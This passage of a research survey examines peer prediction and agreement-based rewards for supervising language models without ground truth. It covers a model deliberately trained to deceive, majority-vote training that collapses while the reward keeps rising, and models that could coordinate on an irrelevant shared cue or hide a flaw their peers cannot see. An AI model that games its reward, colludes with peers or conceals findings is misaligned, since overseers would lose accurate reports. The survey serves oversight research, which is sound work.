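The GPQA results are hard to interpret. Every method scored below the roughly 25% expected from guessing, since GPQA questions normally have four options. Chen and colleagues don't say whether they changed the number of options. With 448 questions, PEG's 22.5% is consistent with guessing. The lowest baseline scored 9.2%, which is much too low to be bad luck and suggests a problem with how the experiment selected or scored answers. If the figures instead measure verdicts of "correct" or "incorrect", guessing would score 50%. Either way, the rise from 18.1% to 22.5% is poor evidence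 that PEG helps with difficult questions.

The weaker models gained the most. On ARC-Challenge, the distilled DeepSeek model rose from 57.2% to 86.2%. Chen and colleagues attribute such gains to honest reporting, which they say draws out what the models already know. But if the model's first labels were its honest judgments, it had no reason to change them under Kong's theorem. The operator also didn't change the model, so the extra 29 points must come from its peers' labels or from information in its own probabilities that its first labels didn't use. For example, a model might approve nearly every answer but be more confident in the right ones.

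Simple voting can't explain PEG's lead over the baselines, since the baselines vote too. But no baseline lets the labellers influence one another, so the experiments can't separate the effect of the determinant reward from the effect of moving weak models towards a strong one. A useful control would keep the same labellers and updates but give one point for each matching label. Another would average the three models' probabilities. The only ablation varies the batch size from 4 to 15. Accuracy stays fairly stable but declines slightly with larger batches on every set except ARC-Easy. Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to the questions in larger batches being less similar.

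Chen and colleagues also print the labels for eight ARC-Challenge answers before and after the updates. Six of the answers are right. The majority verdict was right on five of the eight before the updates and six afterwards, but only because the majority now approved everything. Two labellers had originally rejected a wrong answer about what cracks the ice on Jupiter's moon Europa, and after the updates all three accepted it. Two labellers now called all eight answers "correct". If these answers formed a single batch, every labeller's final reward would be zero, because each pair includes a labeller that never uses the label "incorrect". Eight answers are too few to show how often this happens, but Chen and colleagues could check by reporting how often the panel rejects wrong answers.

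### Mutual ranking without payments

Pooling models' judgments can be useful even without rewarding them for honesty. In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answer the same questions and then rank all six anonymized answers, including their own. They combined the rankings with the *Kemeny–Young method*, which chooses the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the individual rankings.

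On school mathematics problems, the panel's overall ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The two rankings put 14 of the 15 pairs of models in the same order. A ranking by the models' accuracy on the same problems had a correlation of only 0.32 with the Arena's.

Gao and colleagues count the panel's closer match to the Arena's popular votes as an advantage over accuracy, but it is one only if the aim is to predict what people like. The mathematics problems have definite answers, so a panel that follows popular votes more closely than it follows accuracy isn't necessarily better at finding the truth. Gao and colleagues also say the panel matched the Arena more closely than accuracy did on every benchmark, but on MMLU the correlation was 0.919 for the panel and 0.932 for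 accuracy.

Models tended to favor their own answers. On a set of general questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave itself an average rank of 3.0, while the other models gave it 3.9. Combining the rankings removed most of this bias, because a single biased vote has little influence when five others disagree with it. Haiku's final average was 3.98 with the models' rankings of themselves and 4.02 without them.

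This result applies to models that gained nothing by ranking well. Gao and colleagues treat the models' preferences as fixed and leave incentives to future work. If developers trained models to finish higher, a model that recognized its closest rival's answer would have a reason to rank that answer last, and the Kemeny–Young method doesn't penalize the model for doing so.

Peer prediction is more useful when participants have a reason to mislead. In *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2026) consider search systems that combine several texts, some of which may be adversarial, into one answer. Their method breaks a draft answer into claims and identifies each source's position on every claim. It then scores the sources with a version of peer prediction over many questions, without ground truth.

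## What happens to models trained on such signals?

PEG changes a panel's labels but not the models themselves. Training a model on peer prediction scores is a harder test, because the model may learn to raise its score without giving better answers. Qiu and colleagues tried this by deliberately damaging a model and then using their scores to repair it.

### Repairing a deceptive model

Llama 3.1 8B answered 50.8% of the questions correctly before Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned it on 50,000 deceptive answers written by a model. They used LoRA, which freezes a model's original parameters and trains a small number of added ones. Accuracy kept falling as training went on.

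To repair the damaged model, they scored answers from four participants, three honest and one instructed to deceive, with SmolLM 135M as the only scoring model. They then paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones and trained the damaged model on 120,000 of these pairs with *direct preference optimization* (DPO).

DPO makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable and the rejected one less probable, compared with a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The loss is −log σ(β(g − h)), where g and h are the changes in the log probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers relative to the frozen copy. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability, and β controls how far the model may drift from the frozen copy. At the start, g and h are both zero and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, raising the preferred answer's log probability by 5 and lowering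 the rejected one's by 15 cuts the loss to 0.13.

Here is the accuracy after 6,400 steps of repair, for three levels of damage.

| Steps of deceptive training | Accuracy when damaged | Accuracy when repaired | Share of the drop recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 43.1% | 47.7% | 60% |
| 5,000 | 37.5% | 44.1% | 50% |
| 7,000 | 34.2% | 43.2% | 54% |

Qiu and colleagues describe this as recovering most of the drop, but the recovery was only 50% to 60%. More training probably wouldn't have closed the gap, since accuracy hardly changed between 3,200 and 6,400 steps. Training on peer prediction still worked better than the same training on pairs ranked by an LLM judge, whether the judge was SmolLM 135M or Mistral 7B, which is about 50 times larger. Models trained on peer prediction also got higher peer prediction scores when Qwen2.5 0.5B did the scoring instead of SmolLM, so they hadn't simply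 learned SmolLM's quirks.

### Recovery or new ability?

The same training had little effect on undamaged models. Qiu and colleagues take this as a hopeful sign for evaluation, because it suggests that ordinary models already behave much as the reward encourages. The result is less encouraging for training, because the scores helped a model recover an ability it already had, and there is no evidence that they can give a model a new one.

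Three of the four participants were honest, so the scores mainly had to ensure that the one deceptive participant's answers were rejected in the preference pairs. The damaged model could then recover by imitating the honest participants. If the operator instead built the pairs from the participants' instructions, always preferring an honest answer to a deceptive one, the accuracy recovered would show how much of the remaining gap is due to errors in the scores and how much to the limits of DPO.

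Qiu and colleagues also conclude that peer prediction is robust against optimization pressure. Their experiment applied little such pressure, because they fixed all the pairs in advance. The model's own new answers were never scored, so it could not discover a kind of answer that SmolLM overrates and produce more of it. In their slides, Qiu and colleagues list training the sources, targets and scoring models together as future work.

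DPO also weakens the incentive that the theorems describe, because it uses only which answer scored higher and ignores by how much. With one honest peer and the pointwise payment, the reviewer who had a bad experience earns more on average by reporting honestly, because her report wins by a lot when her peer also says "bad". But her peer says "good" 52% of the time, and then the lie scores higher. If a trainer compared the two reports by rank, the lie would win 52% of the comparisons, so lying would again be the better choice, as it was when the operator paid one dollar for a match. Adding up the payments from several peers helps. With three honest peers, the honest report wins about 72% of the time.

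### Participants who learn by trial

Participants who learn from their rewards may never reach the honest equilibrium that the theorems describe. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) studies this problem with participants who answer a long series of questions and adjust their reporting according to past rewards. The reward rule refines the one that subtracts the rate at which reports on different products match.

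A common minimum standard for a learner is *no regret*, meaning that in the long run it earns about as much per question as the best single strategy would have earned. Feng, Yu and Chen show that this standard doesn't guarantee honesty. If every reviewer says "good" about everything, every strategy earns zero, so the reviewers all meet the standard.

Participants who choose from a short list of reporting strategies provably become honest if their updates depend only on the total reward each strategy would have earned so far. One such update method, multiplicative weights, makes a strategy exponentially more likely to be chosen as its total grows. Training a language model is very different, since each update changes many parameters at once and affects the answers to every question. This result is therefore a reason for optimism, but it doesn't guarantee that a language model trained this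 way will become honest.

Peer prediction entered machine learning earlier, as a way to cope with bad labels. *Peer Loss Functions* (Liu and Guo, 2020) treats a classifier and its noisy training labels as two participants. The classifier's loss is its error on one example, minus the error when its prediction for a second, random example is compared with the label of a third. Because of this subtraction, a classifier gains nothing by always giving the same answer.

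Suppose annotators mislabel 20% of positive examples and 10% of negative ones at random. The noise multiplies the expected loss by 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7 for every classifier, so the same classifier is still the best, and the trainer doesn't need to know the error rates. The same factor appeared in the determinant payment. The argument requires that mistakes depend only on an example's true class, and the simplest version also requires the two classes to be equally common. If the annotators all mislabel the same kind of example, the classifier learns to mislabel it too.

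### Internal Coherence Maximization

A related method needs only one model and no participants. Wen, Ankner and colleagues describe *Internal Coherence Maximization* (ICM) in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). It starts with a set of unlabelled claims, such as proposed solutions to mathematics problems, and searches for true-or-false labels that predict one another. A labelling D gets the score

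U(D) = α × (sum over examples of log P(label given the example and all the other labelled examples)) − (number of contradictions).

The probabilities come from a pretrained model with no further training, and α sets the balance between the two parts. Peer prediction compares answers to the same question, whereas ICM scores each label by how well the labels on all the other questions predict it.

The second part of the score counts contradictions, such as calling two solutions to the same problem correct when their final answers differ. Wen and colleagues include it because a model that sees a long list of claims all labelled "true" will confidently predict "true" for the next one. The labels would then predict one another almost perfectly but carry no information, like those of the reviewers who always say "bad". As Wen and colleagues word it, the rule would still allow every solution to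 be labelled "false", so the search has to avoid that labelling because the objective doesn't exclude it.

The algorithm starts with about eight examples that have random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions. Suppose "5 + 5 = 8" is already labeled true, and the algorithm adds "5 + 5 = 10". The two can't both be true, so the algorithm compares the allowed combinations of labels and keeps the one with the highest score, which can correct the earlier mistake. It accepts the new set if it scores higher than the old one. To avoid getting stuck early, it sometimes accepts a lower-scoring set too, with a probability that shrinks with the size of the drop and as the search goes on. The operator then fine-tunes the model on the resulting labels.

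Training with ICM worked as well as fine-tuning on the correct labels on two tests, judging solutions to school mathematics problems and spotting common misconceptions. For misconceptions, this held for Llama 3.1 70B, but the 8B model did somewhat worse with ICM. On a third test, choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies, ICM beat training on human labels. Part of that advantage may come from noise in the human labels, because one annotator labeled each training example, while the test answers came from a majority of four.

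Wen and colleagues also tested a task on which the model is clearly better than people. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, their human annotators identified the man's post about 60% of the time. ICM reached 80%, the same as training on correct labels. This is a small piece of direct evidence that label-free training can elicit an ability that human supervisors lack.

They then trained a chat assistant without human labels. ICM labelled 6,000 comparisons between replies, and a first reward model was trained on those labels. That model labelled the rest of a set of nearly 400,000 comparisons, which was used to train a final reward model. The final model scored 75.0% on a standard test of reward models, against 72.2% for one trained on human labels. An assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku and trained with the final model won 60% of comparisons against one trained with the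 human-supervised reward model. Another reward model, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged these comparisons, so the result shows only which replies that model scored higher.

ICM fails if the model doesn't already have the concept. Wen and colleagues made up a reader who likes any poem that mentions the sun, and asked only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing. Its objective favors whichever labelling is easiest for the model to continue, and nothing in it points to this reader's taste or to the truth.

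Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested what happens when that labelling isn't the true one, using both label-free methods and methods that train on easy questions with known answers. ICM takes a lot of compute, so they used a related method that needs less and that earlier work had found about as accurate. The model labels the data, then relabels it several times, each time with its previous labels as examples in the prompt.

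In one test, each mathematics problem came with a right and a wrong solution, and the researchers added an irrelevant feature to one of the two at random, such as extra punctuation or a character who agrees with the solution. Accuracy fell most for the features that stood out most to the model. Another test used political statements that were accurate or inaccurate and leaned left or right. Most methods sorted the statements by political leaning even when the prompt asked about accuracy. Labels that follow political leaning are perfectly coherent, so coherence can't rule them out.

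Canavan and colleagues ran two other tests without conveniences that standard benchmarks provide. In one, they trained on sets of computer commands of which 99% or even 100% were safe, as they might be in practice, and then tested whether the methods could pick out malicious ones. In the other, they mixed political opinions, which have no correct label, into mathematics problems to see whether the methods would be less confident about the opinions. No method reliably did well on any of these challenges. Combining several label-free predictors, or adding some labelled easy questions, helped only partly.

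### Rewarding the majority answer

*Test-time reinforcement learning*, which Zuo and others introduced in 2025, directly rewards agreement among a model's own answers. The model answers the same question many times, and the most common final answer serves as the label. Each response that matches the label earns one point, and the others earn nothing. The method is named for training on the test questions themselves, without their answers. Zuo and others reported that it roughly tripled the accuracy of a 7B mathematics model on AIME 2024, a hard competition for school students.

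Such gains are possible because a model's most common answer can be right even when most of its answers are wrong. If 40% of its responses give the right answer and the rest are scattered among many wrong ones, the right answer is the most common, and training makes the model give it every time. But a majority vote would have found the same answer without any training.

On harder questions, the most common answer, which is used as the label, is often wrong. Suppose that out of 64 responses, 20 give the same wrong answer, 10 give the right answer and 34 give other wrong answers. The label is wrong, but 53% of the rewards are still right, because the 34 other wrong responses correctly get no reward. For this reason, *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) measures the accuracy of the individual rewards separately from the accuracy of the labels.

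The other 47% cause the harm. Many of these studies use *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes responses with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. In the example, the popular wrong answer gets +1.48, while every other response, including the ten right ones, gets −0.67. Once 63 of the 64 responses give the wrong answer, a single right answer gets −7.94.

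*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a self-reinforcing loop in training on majority-vote labels. When the majority answer is wrong, each update gives it more votes, which makes the label look more certain. The majority is also wrong much more often on harder questions, so the method is least reliable where correct answers are hardest to obtain.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) gives the clearest example of the loop. During majority-vote training of Qwen3 1.7B, the average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. By the end, the model answered "1" to almost every question. That answer is correct for about 2.4% of the questions, which accounts for all the remaining accuracy. The model reached the uninformative equilibrium without any intent to collude, because frequent answers received a higher reward than rare ones.

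*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar collapse for Qwen2.5 1.5B on AIME 2025. Hardly any of the majority answers were right at the start. As training continued, the model's responses to each question became nearly unanimous and its accuracy fell to zero. In another experiment, drawing more responses per question made training steadier, but a larger sample only identifies the model's most common answer more reliably, whether or not that answer is right.

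An operator without correct answers sees only the rising reward. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* treats a growing gap between the majority-vote reward and the true reward as the sign of trouble, but computing the true reward requires labels. Some collapses are visible without labels, such as when a model answers "1" to every question. A model that settles on a different wrong answer for each question would be much harder to catch.

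*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding the top answer only if it has a large share of the votes and a clear lead over the second. This rule would probably have withheld the reward in the example with 20 votes out of 64. It can't help with mistakes that the model makes confidently, which the loop produces once it is under way. *Don't Peek at the Answer* lets the reward act directly only on the reasoning before the final answer. In that experiment, accuracy stayed close to that of a model trained on correct answers.

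### Peer prediction as a live reward

Prelec's Bayesian truth serum also depends on how common an answer is, but it rewards an answer only for being more common than the respondents predicted. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, 2026) used it as the reward in GRPO to reduce *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to adopt whatever view the user expresses. Unlike the pairs of Qiu and colleagues, these rewards apply to new answers the model writes during training.

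The model receives a true-or-false question and a user's opinion, and responds 64 times. Each response contains an answer and a prediction of how many people would say "true". The reward has two parts, an information score and a prediction score. The information score is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's actual share of the 64 responses to its predicted share, which is the geometric mean of the predictions. The prediction score rises as the response's own prediction gets closer to the actual shares.

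Suppose the user insists that the answer is "true", a quarter of the responses agree, and every response includes a prediction that 40% will agree. "True" then has an information score of log(0.25 / 0.40), or −0.47, and "false" has one of log(0.75 / 0.60), or 0.22. But if the predictions had been only 15%, "true" would score 0.51 and "false" −0.13. The reward therefore discourages sycophancy only if the predictions account for it, which the prediction score encourages.

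Using one model for all 64 respondents helps in theory, because copies of the same model with the same prompt automatically share a prior. Under this and other assumptions, Mytsyk and colleagues prove that in a large enough group, a sycophantic answer scores lower on average than one that reports the model's own belief. They add that this doesn't prove training will reduce sycophancy, and that the model's belief may be wrong.

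Copies of a model also have a drawback as peers. *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (2026) explains that the mutual information between two runs of a model can't exceed the information that one run carries about the task, and may be lower. Neither quantity measures accuracy, because a model that gave a different wrong answer to each question, and repeated those answers on every run, would get the maximum score.

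Training with this reward made SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, less easily swayed by users' opinions, as Mytsyk and colleagues had hoped. The user's opinion changed the model's answer to 23% of the test questions before training and 4% afterwards. Accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Without pressure, accuracy fell by two percentage points, well within chance for 100 questions. As in the repair of the deceptive Llama model, the training recovered answers that the model could already give.

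| Reward for SmolLM3 | Change in answers flipped, in points | Change in accuracy under pressure, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores | −19 | +13 |
| Information score only | +24 | −29 |
| Prediction score only | −14 | +11 |
| Correct answers | −18 | +17 |

When trained on the information score alone, the model ended up giving one answer to nearly everything during validation. Majority voting fails in the same way. If the answers become uniform before the predictions adjust, the uniform answer is more common than predicted and earns a reward. Once the answers and predictions are both unanimous, every response earns zero, so the full reward neither reinforces the uniform answer nor moves the model away from it.

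The success of the prediction score alone is harder to explain, because that score doesn't depend on the answer. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest that telling the model in the prompt that it will be rewarded for surprisingly common answers may have had an effect of its own. They didn't test this, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the incentive in their theorem.

The result also did not carry over well to other models. On the same questions, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B showed no significant change. They became slightly more sycophantic under a prompt that asked only for an answer, and somewhat less under the one that also asked for a prediction. Phi-3 improved significantly under the second prompt, but its training collapsed onto a single answer, and the researchers used correct answers to choose an earlier version. In a second test, where the user kept pushing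 for five turns, all five models held their position for longer on average, and the increase was significant for three of them. Each setting had only one training run.

Training on correct labels, where they exist, also takes far less computation. Fine-tuning SmolLM3 on labelled examples with made-up user opinions cut its flipped answers to 1% with about an eightieth of the computation.

Mytsyk and colleagues also tried three other peer prediction rewards. Two versions of a robust truth serum, which is incentive compatible in groups as small as three, brought no significant improvement. A simpler scheme with weaker guarantees, the *peer truth serum*, worked about as well as the original. It rewards an answer for matching a peer's, and the reward is larger if that answer has been rare in the past. The researchers conjecture that sycophancy falls because of the extra reward for rare answers,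 and that the strength of the theoretical guarantees matters less. They name the reward of Qiu and colleagues as another candidate but did not test it.

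## Do the scores reward accuracy or agreement?

When researchers trained models on majority-vote labels, the reward sometimes rose while accuracy collapsed, because the reward measured only agreement. Peer prediction may do better, depending on whether it rewards participants for agreeing with other answers, stating what they believe, or being correct.

The circle puzzle shows that honesty, accuracy and agreement are different things. Someone who sincerely thinks the answer is 3 is honest and agrees with most people, but is wrong. Someone who knows the answer is 4 but says 3 to fit in also agrees with most people, but is dishonest. Someone who believes the answer is 4 and says so is honest and right, but agrees with few people.

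### What the theorems leave out

The theorems are about honesty. The correct answer to the question appears in neither Theorem 1 nor its proof.

Qiu and colleagues do refer to accuracy in their informal explanation. They argue that honest, informative answers are better at predicting the true state of the world, and therefore at predicting other answers. They also describe pointwise mutual information as measuring how much a match is due to two participants converging on the truth rather than to coincidence.

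Two answers can also match for reasons other than accuracy. Both participants may have learned the same mistake, fallen for the same trick or noticed the same irrelevant feature. A high average score over many questions is good evidence that the matches aren't coincidental, but it can't show whether the answers matched because they were correct.

### When honest answers are also accurate

Rewarding honesty favors accuracy under some conditions. Suppose the answer to each question is "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and participants make mistakes independently of one another. If everyone is honest and the scoring model's probabilities are accurate, a source expects to earn the following from each peer.

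| Source's accuracy | Peers guess (50%) | Peers 60% accurate | Peers 70% accurate | Peers 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 0.003 | 0.013 | 0.052 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.013 | 0.052 | 0.222 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.020 | 0.082 | 0.368 |

A more accurate source earns more, as long as the peers know something. If the peers are right 70% of the time, a source with 90% accuracy earns four times as much as one with 70% accuracy. As with the determinant payment, the operator could rank these sources without knowing any correct answers.

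However, the scores would be the same if every right answer became wrong and every wrong answer became right. Two participants who are each right 70% of the time match on 58% of questions, and so do two who are each right 30% of the time. The operator can't distinguish these cases from the reports alone, and so has to assume that participants usually do better than chance. The majority of eleven independent participants is right 92% of the time if each is right 70% of the time, but wrong 92% of the time if each is right 30% of the time.

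Where the conditions roughly hold, agreement can be useful. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used a consensus of different models to choose among twelve candidate answers from one strong model. This method selected right answers more often than any other method tested that didn't use the answer key. On the benchmark where it helped most, it was right on 56.7% of questions, compared with 36.7% for a vote among the strong model's own answers. The paper attributes this advantage to the models making different errors. The models weren't rewarded for agreeing, so the result doesn't show what would happen if developers trained them on the consensus.

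### A shared cue and a private clue

Even if participants make independent mistakes, the scores may not reward accuracy when participants can report something irrelevant that they have in common. Suppose two models answer a yes-or-no question. Both can see a cue, such as whether the question has an even number of words, that is unrelated to the answer and as random as a fair coin flip. Each model also has a private clue to the truth that is right 70% of the time, and the two clues are independent given the truth.

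An operator who scores models by mutual information gives each model the following reward, measured in *nats*, the unit of information when logarithms are natural.

| What both models report | Expected reward in nats |
|---|---|
| Only the clue | 0.013 |
| Only the cue | 0.693 |
| Both | 0.706 |

The clues match only 58% of the time, so knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other only slightly. The cues always match, so knowing one removes all uncertainty about the other, which is worth log 2, or 0.693. The cue and the clue are independent, so the reward for reporting both is the sum of the rewards for reporting each.

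A full, honest report gets the highest reward, as the theorem implies. But less than 2% of the reward is for content about the truth. If one model improved its clue from 70% accuracy to 90%, its total reward would rise by less than 6%. If it stopped working on the question and reported only the cue, its reward would fall by less than 2%.

The problem is worse if each model can report only one bit, such as "yes" or "no". Each model earns 0.013 if both report the clue, but 0.693, about 54 times as much, if both use their answers to signal the cue, which carries no information about the truth. Maximizing reward would therefore favor signaling the cue. Both arrangements are stable, because a model that switches alone earns zero.

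Theorem 1 doesn't rule this out. It considers only strategies that transform a participant's private answer. If the private answer is the clue, those strategies don't include reporting the cue. If it is the cue and clue together, nobody can report it honestly in one bit. Compressing a private answer into a simpler report can cause problems even without an irrelevant cue. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) considers graders who form a detailed impression of an essay but can report only "high" or "low". Schemes that are truthful when the impression has just two values generally stop being truthful here, because a grader whose impression is close to the dividing line may gain by misreporting it.

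Longer answers avoid this limit because a model can write about both the cue and the clue. But they also contain more predictable, irrelevant material, so Xu and colleagues remove writing style before computing GEM.

*Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) gives a similar example, in which graders can see an essay's length perfectly, judge its writing with 90% accuracy and judge its quality with 70% accuracy. Well-written essays are usually good, but length is unrelated to quality. If a grader's peers honestly report all three, the grader earns 0.693 for reporting length and 0.919 for reporting length and writing. Judging quality as well takes the most effort but adds only 0.0115. The paper was a response to *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016), which had distinguished the information an operator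 wants from irrelevant information that graders can obtain and agree on with little effort.

The proposed remedy is to pay for each kind of information separately, and only for what it adds to the kinds that take less effort to obtain. GEM-S does something similar when it gives the scoring model a synopsis. Under the remedy, the operator sets a high price for the information that matters. In the essay example, the lowest prices that work are about 424 per nat for quality, 0.56 for writing and almost nothing for length.

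Such a high price also magnifies errors. If the operator's estimate of the information about quality is off by 0.01 nats, the payment changes by 4.2, when the intended payment is only 5. Language models are far less precise than this with written answers, as the widely differing scores on GRE-bench showed. The operator must also know which kinds of information take little effort to obtain, or learn this from a large number of tasks. At least two participants have to report the most valuable kind, so that the operator can compare their reports.

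### Knowledge that only one model has

This last condition matters a great deal for supervising advanced AI. Qiu and colleagues concede in their slides that a model earns nothing for reporting something that has no bearing on any other participant's answer.

Suppose a model finds a subtle gap in a long proof, and its peers are too weak to notice it. They would write the same reviews whether or not the gap was there, so telling a scoring model with accurate probabilities about the gap would not change its forecast of their reviews. The model that found the gap therefore gets the same score whether it reports the gap or hides it. Inventing a gap in a valid proof would not lower its score either, as long as the peers' reviews had no connection with the claim.

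In practice, even a small incentive could break a tie like this and determine what the model says, for example if finding the gap takes effort or another part of the training rewards reassuring reviews. An imperfect scoring model might also overestimate the chance that the peers will mention the gap, and so penalize the only participant that reported it.

Most cases are less extreme, because weaker peers usually know something. But the table above shows that the reward shrinks quickly as peers become less accurate. A source that is always right earns 0.020 per peer when its peers are right 60% of the time. A source that is right only 70% of the time earns more than twice as much, 0.052, when its peers are right 90% of the time. The reward for accuracy is therefore weakest on questions that nobody else can answer well, which are the ones where supervisors most need help.

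In *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, Waggoner and Chen (2014) study games that pay two players for giving the same answer. A player who recognizes a woodcock in a picture may type "bird" instead, because her partner might not know the species. They prove that such games can elicit *common knowledge*, which is what both players know, know that they both know, and so on. They also prove that no scheme can reliably elicit anything more specific without checking the answers or restricting what the participants might know.

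Peer prediction can elicit a participant's private information because it requires that information to change the forecast of her peer's report. A bad experience with a product meets this condition, since other buyers may have had one too, but the gap in the proof doesn't change the forecast.

As a remedy, Qiu and colleagues suggest a large and diverse group of both people and models. They call this a heuristic and not a robust solution, and there are several reasons to agree.

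The suggestion relies on a participant's beliefs. A model that reasons about its reward might disclose a fact because somebody else could know it too. But a model in training learns from the rewards it actually receives. If nobody else knows the fact, disclosing it never brings a reward, however large the group is.

A larger group also dilutes the reward unless many of the new members share the knowledge. Suppose a source and one of its 100 peers know the answer to a yes-or-no question, and the other 99 guess. The source receives a reward of 0.693 from the informed peer and zero from the rest, for an average of about 0.007. If the operator adds up the rewards instead of averaging them, the source keeps the full 0.693, but the scoring model's errors on the other 99 answers could easily outweigh it.

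Variety is hard to obtain too. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) estimates that ten model judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The operator needs another participant that knows the same facts but makes different mistakes. Adding people or weaker models doesn't provide one if the model being supervised is far more capable than all of them, but a comparable model from another developer might.

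*Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* proposes a different way to use copies of the same model, which would share its knowledge. The operator keeps one answer and runs the model repeatedly on the same question until it gives that answer again. The operator also runs the model on a series of new questions until the same answer appears. If the answer returns quickly on the original question but slowly on the others, it must depend on the question. The payment is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, with one term for each failed run on the new questions, minus the same kind of sum for the original question. If a match takes five runs on new questions and two on the original, the payment is 2.08 − 1 = 1.08.

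On average, this payment equals the mutual information between the question and the model's answer, so a model can earn it for knowledge that no peer has. It also doesn't penalize the source for a peer's noise. In the paper's example, each run of a model reports a random bit with some chance of error. If that chance is 30%, each report carries 0.082 nats of information about the bit but only 0.013 about another report, the same as the clues in the example above.

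But the score measures how strongly the answer depends on any feature of the question, including irrelevant ones. A model that always reported the cue would score 0.693 here too, and a model that was consistently wrong would score as high as one that was consistently right. The scheme works without peers, but it loses the independent mistakes that linked honesty with accuracy.

### How the scores differ from a vote

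Peer prediction still has advantages over counting votes. Qiu and colleagues point out that nobody can take a majority vote over long written arguments. Even with only a few possible answers, a score that rewards surprising agreement can favor a minority answer.

Most people say Florida is the American state closest to Africa, but the answer is Maine. Kong and Schoenebeck use this example to argue that earlier peer prediction schemes, whose main idea they describe as a "clever majority vote", can lead experts to say Florida. That is true if the operator pays for matches, but the pointwise payment can do better.

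Suppose the correct answer is Maine, and either 10% or 50% of people know it, with equal probability. Everyone else says Florida. Before reading any answers, the scoring model assigns a probability of 0.30 to a given person saying Maine. An expert treats her own knowledge as evidence that more people know the answer, so she thinks a peer will say Maine with probability 0.43. If the operator pays a dollar for a match, she expects 43 cents for saying Maine and 57 cents for saying Florida. Under the pointwise payment, she expects 0.04 for Maine and −0.05 for Florida, so she tells the truth even though she expects to be in the minority.

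This depends on her sharing the scoring model's prior. If she is sure that nobody else knows, she expects to score −0.21 for answering Maine and 0.08 for answering Florida. She then has a reason to hide what she knows, just as she would if the operator rewarded matching answers.

The score can even reward an expert for disagreeing. Suppose the earlier yes-or-no questions are so misleading that the peers are right only 30% of the time. A source that is right 90% of the time then disagrees with each peer on 66% of questions. If the scoring model accounts for how misleading the questions are, a "yes" from this source makes it predict "no" from the others. The source scores 0.052 per peer, the same as if the peers were right 70% of the time. But if the scoring model is based on the wrong assumption that the peers are right 70% of the time, the source scores −0.16.

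An informed minority can score well if its answers help the scoring model predict everyone else's. The survey *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes peer prediction as better than paying for agreement because it accounts for how people form their beliefs, but notes that participants can game both.

A more practical objection is that honest answers might score well only because they resemble one another and most participants are honest. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this would greatly reduce the method's value. They respond with the test that used three unrelated models and had no honest majority. There they also compared each deceptive model with the honest copy of the same model, so differences in ability between the model families can't explain the result.

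But in another of their experiments, honest participants could score lower than deceptive ones even when there were equal numbers of each. Four copies of Llama 3.1 8B answered the questions, and one, two or three of them were deceptive. With Mistral 7B as the scoring model, a single deceptive copy scored lower than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive copies scored higher. With SmolLM 360M, the honest copies scored higher when one or two copies were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were. Even then, a participant's honest answers scored higher on average than its own deceptive ones when the other answers were held fixed.

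Mistral's preference appeared even when the groups were the same size, so it can't be the result of one group being larger. The deceptive copies all had the same instructions about style, which may have made their answers easier to predict from one another. Rewriting all the answers in one style before scoring would test this.

All these experiments compare models that were trying to deceive with models that weren't, so they test honesty, not accuracy. Testing accuracy would require a group of only honest participants and a separate analysis of the questions most of them get wrong. If the few right answers scored higher on those questions, similarity to the majority couldn't explain the higher scores.

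## What happens when models share errors or coordinate?

If models make independent mistakes, an operator can rank them by accuracy without knowing any correct answers. The operator counts how often each model gives the same answer as one other model, the *reference*. *Poor-Supervised Evaluation for SuperLLM via Mutual Consistency* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2024) proves that this works if the supply of questions is unlimited, the reference does better than guessing, and its answers are independent of those of the models being ranked. The method is meant for questions that nobody can label, such as whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, is true.

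The theorem is about measuring models that aren't trying to rank well, so rewarding agreement doesn't risk rewarding lies, but it is difficult to ensure that the models are independent.

### Agreement with an independent reference

For yes-or-no questions, the proof takes one line. Suppose a model is right with probability p and the reference with probability q. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

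pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − q + (2q − 1)p.

When questions have two possible answers and a model's errors are independent of the reference's, a more accurate model agrees with the reference more often, provided the reference is right more than half the time. If the reference is right 70% of the time, a model with 90% accuracy agrees with it on 66% of questions, and a model with 70% accuracy agrees on 58%.

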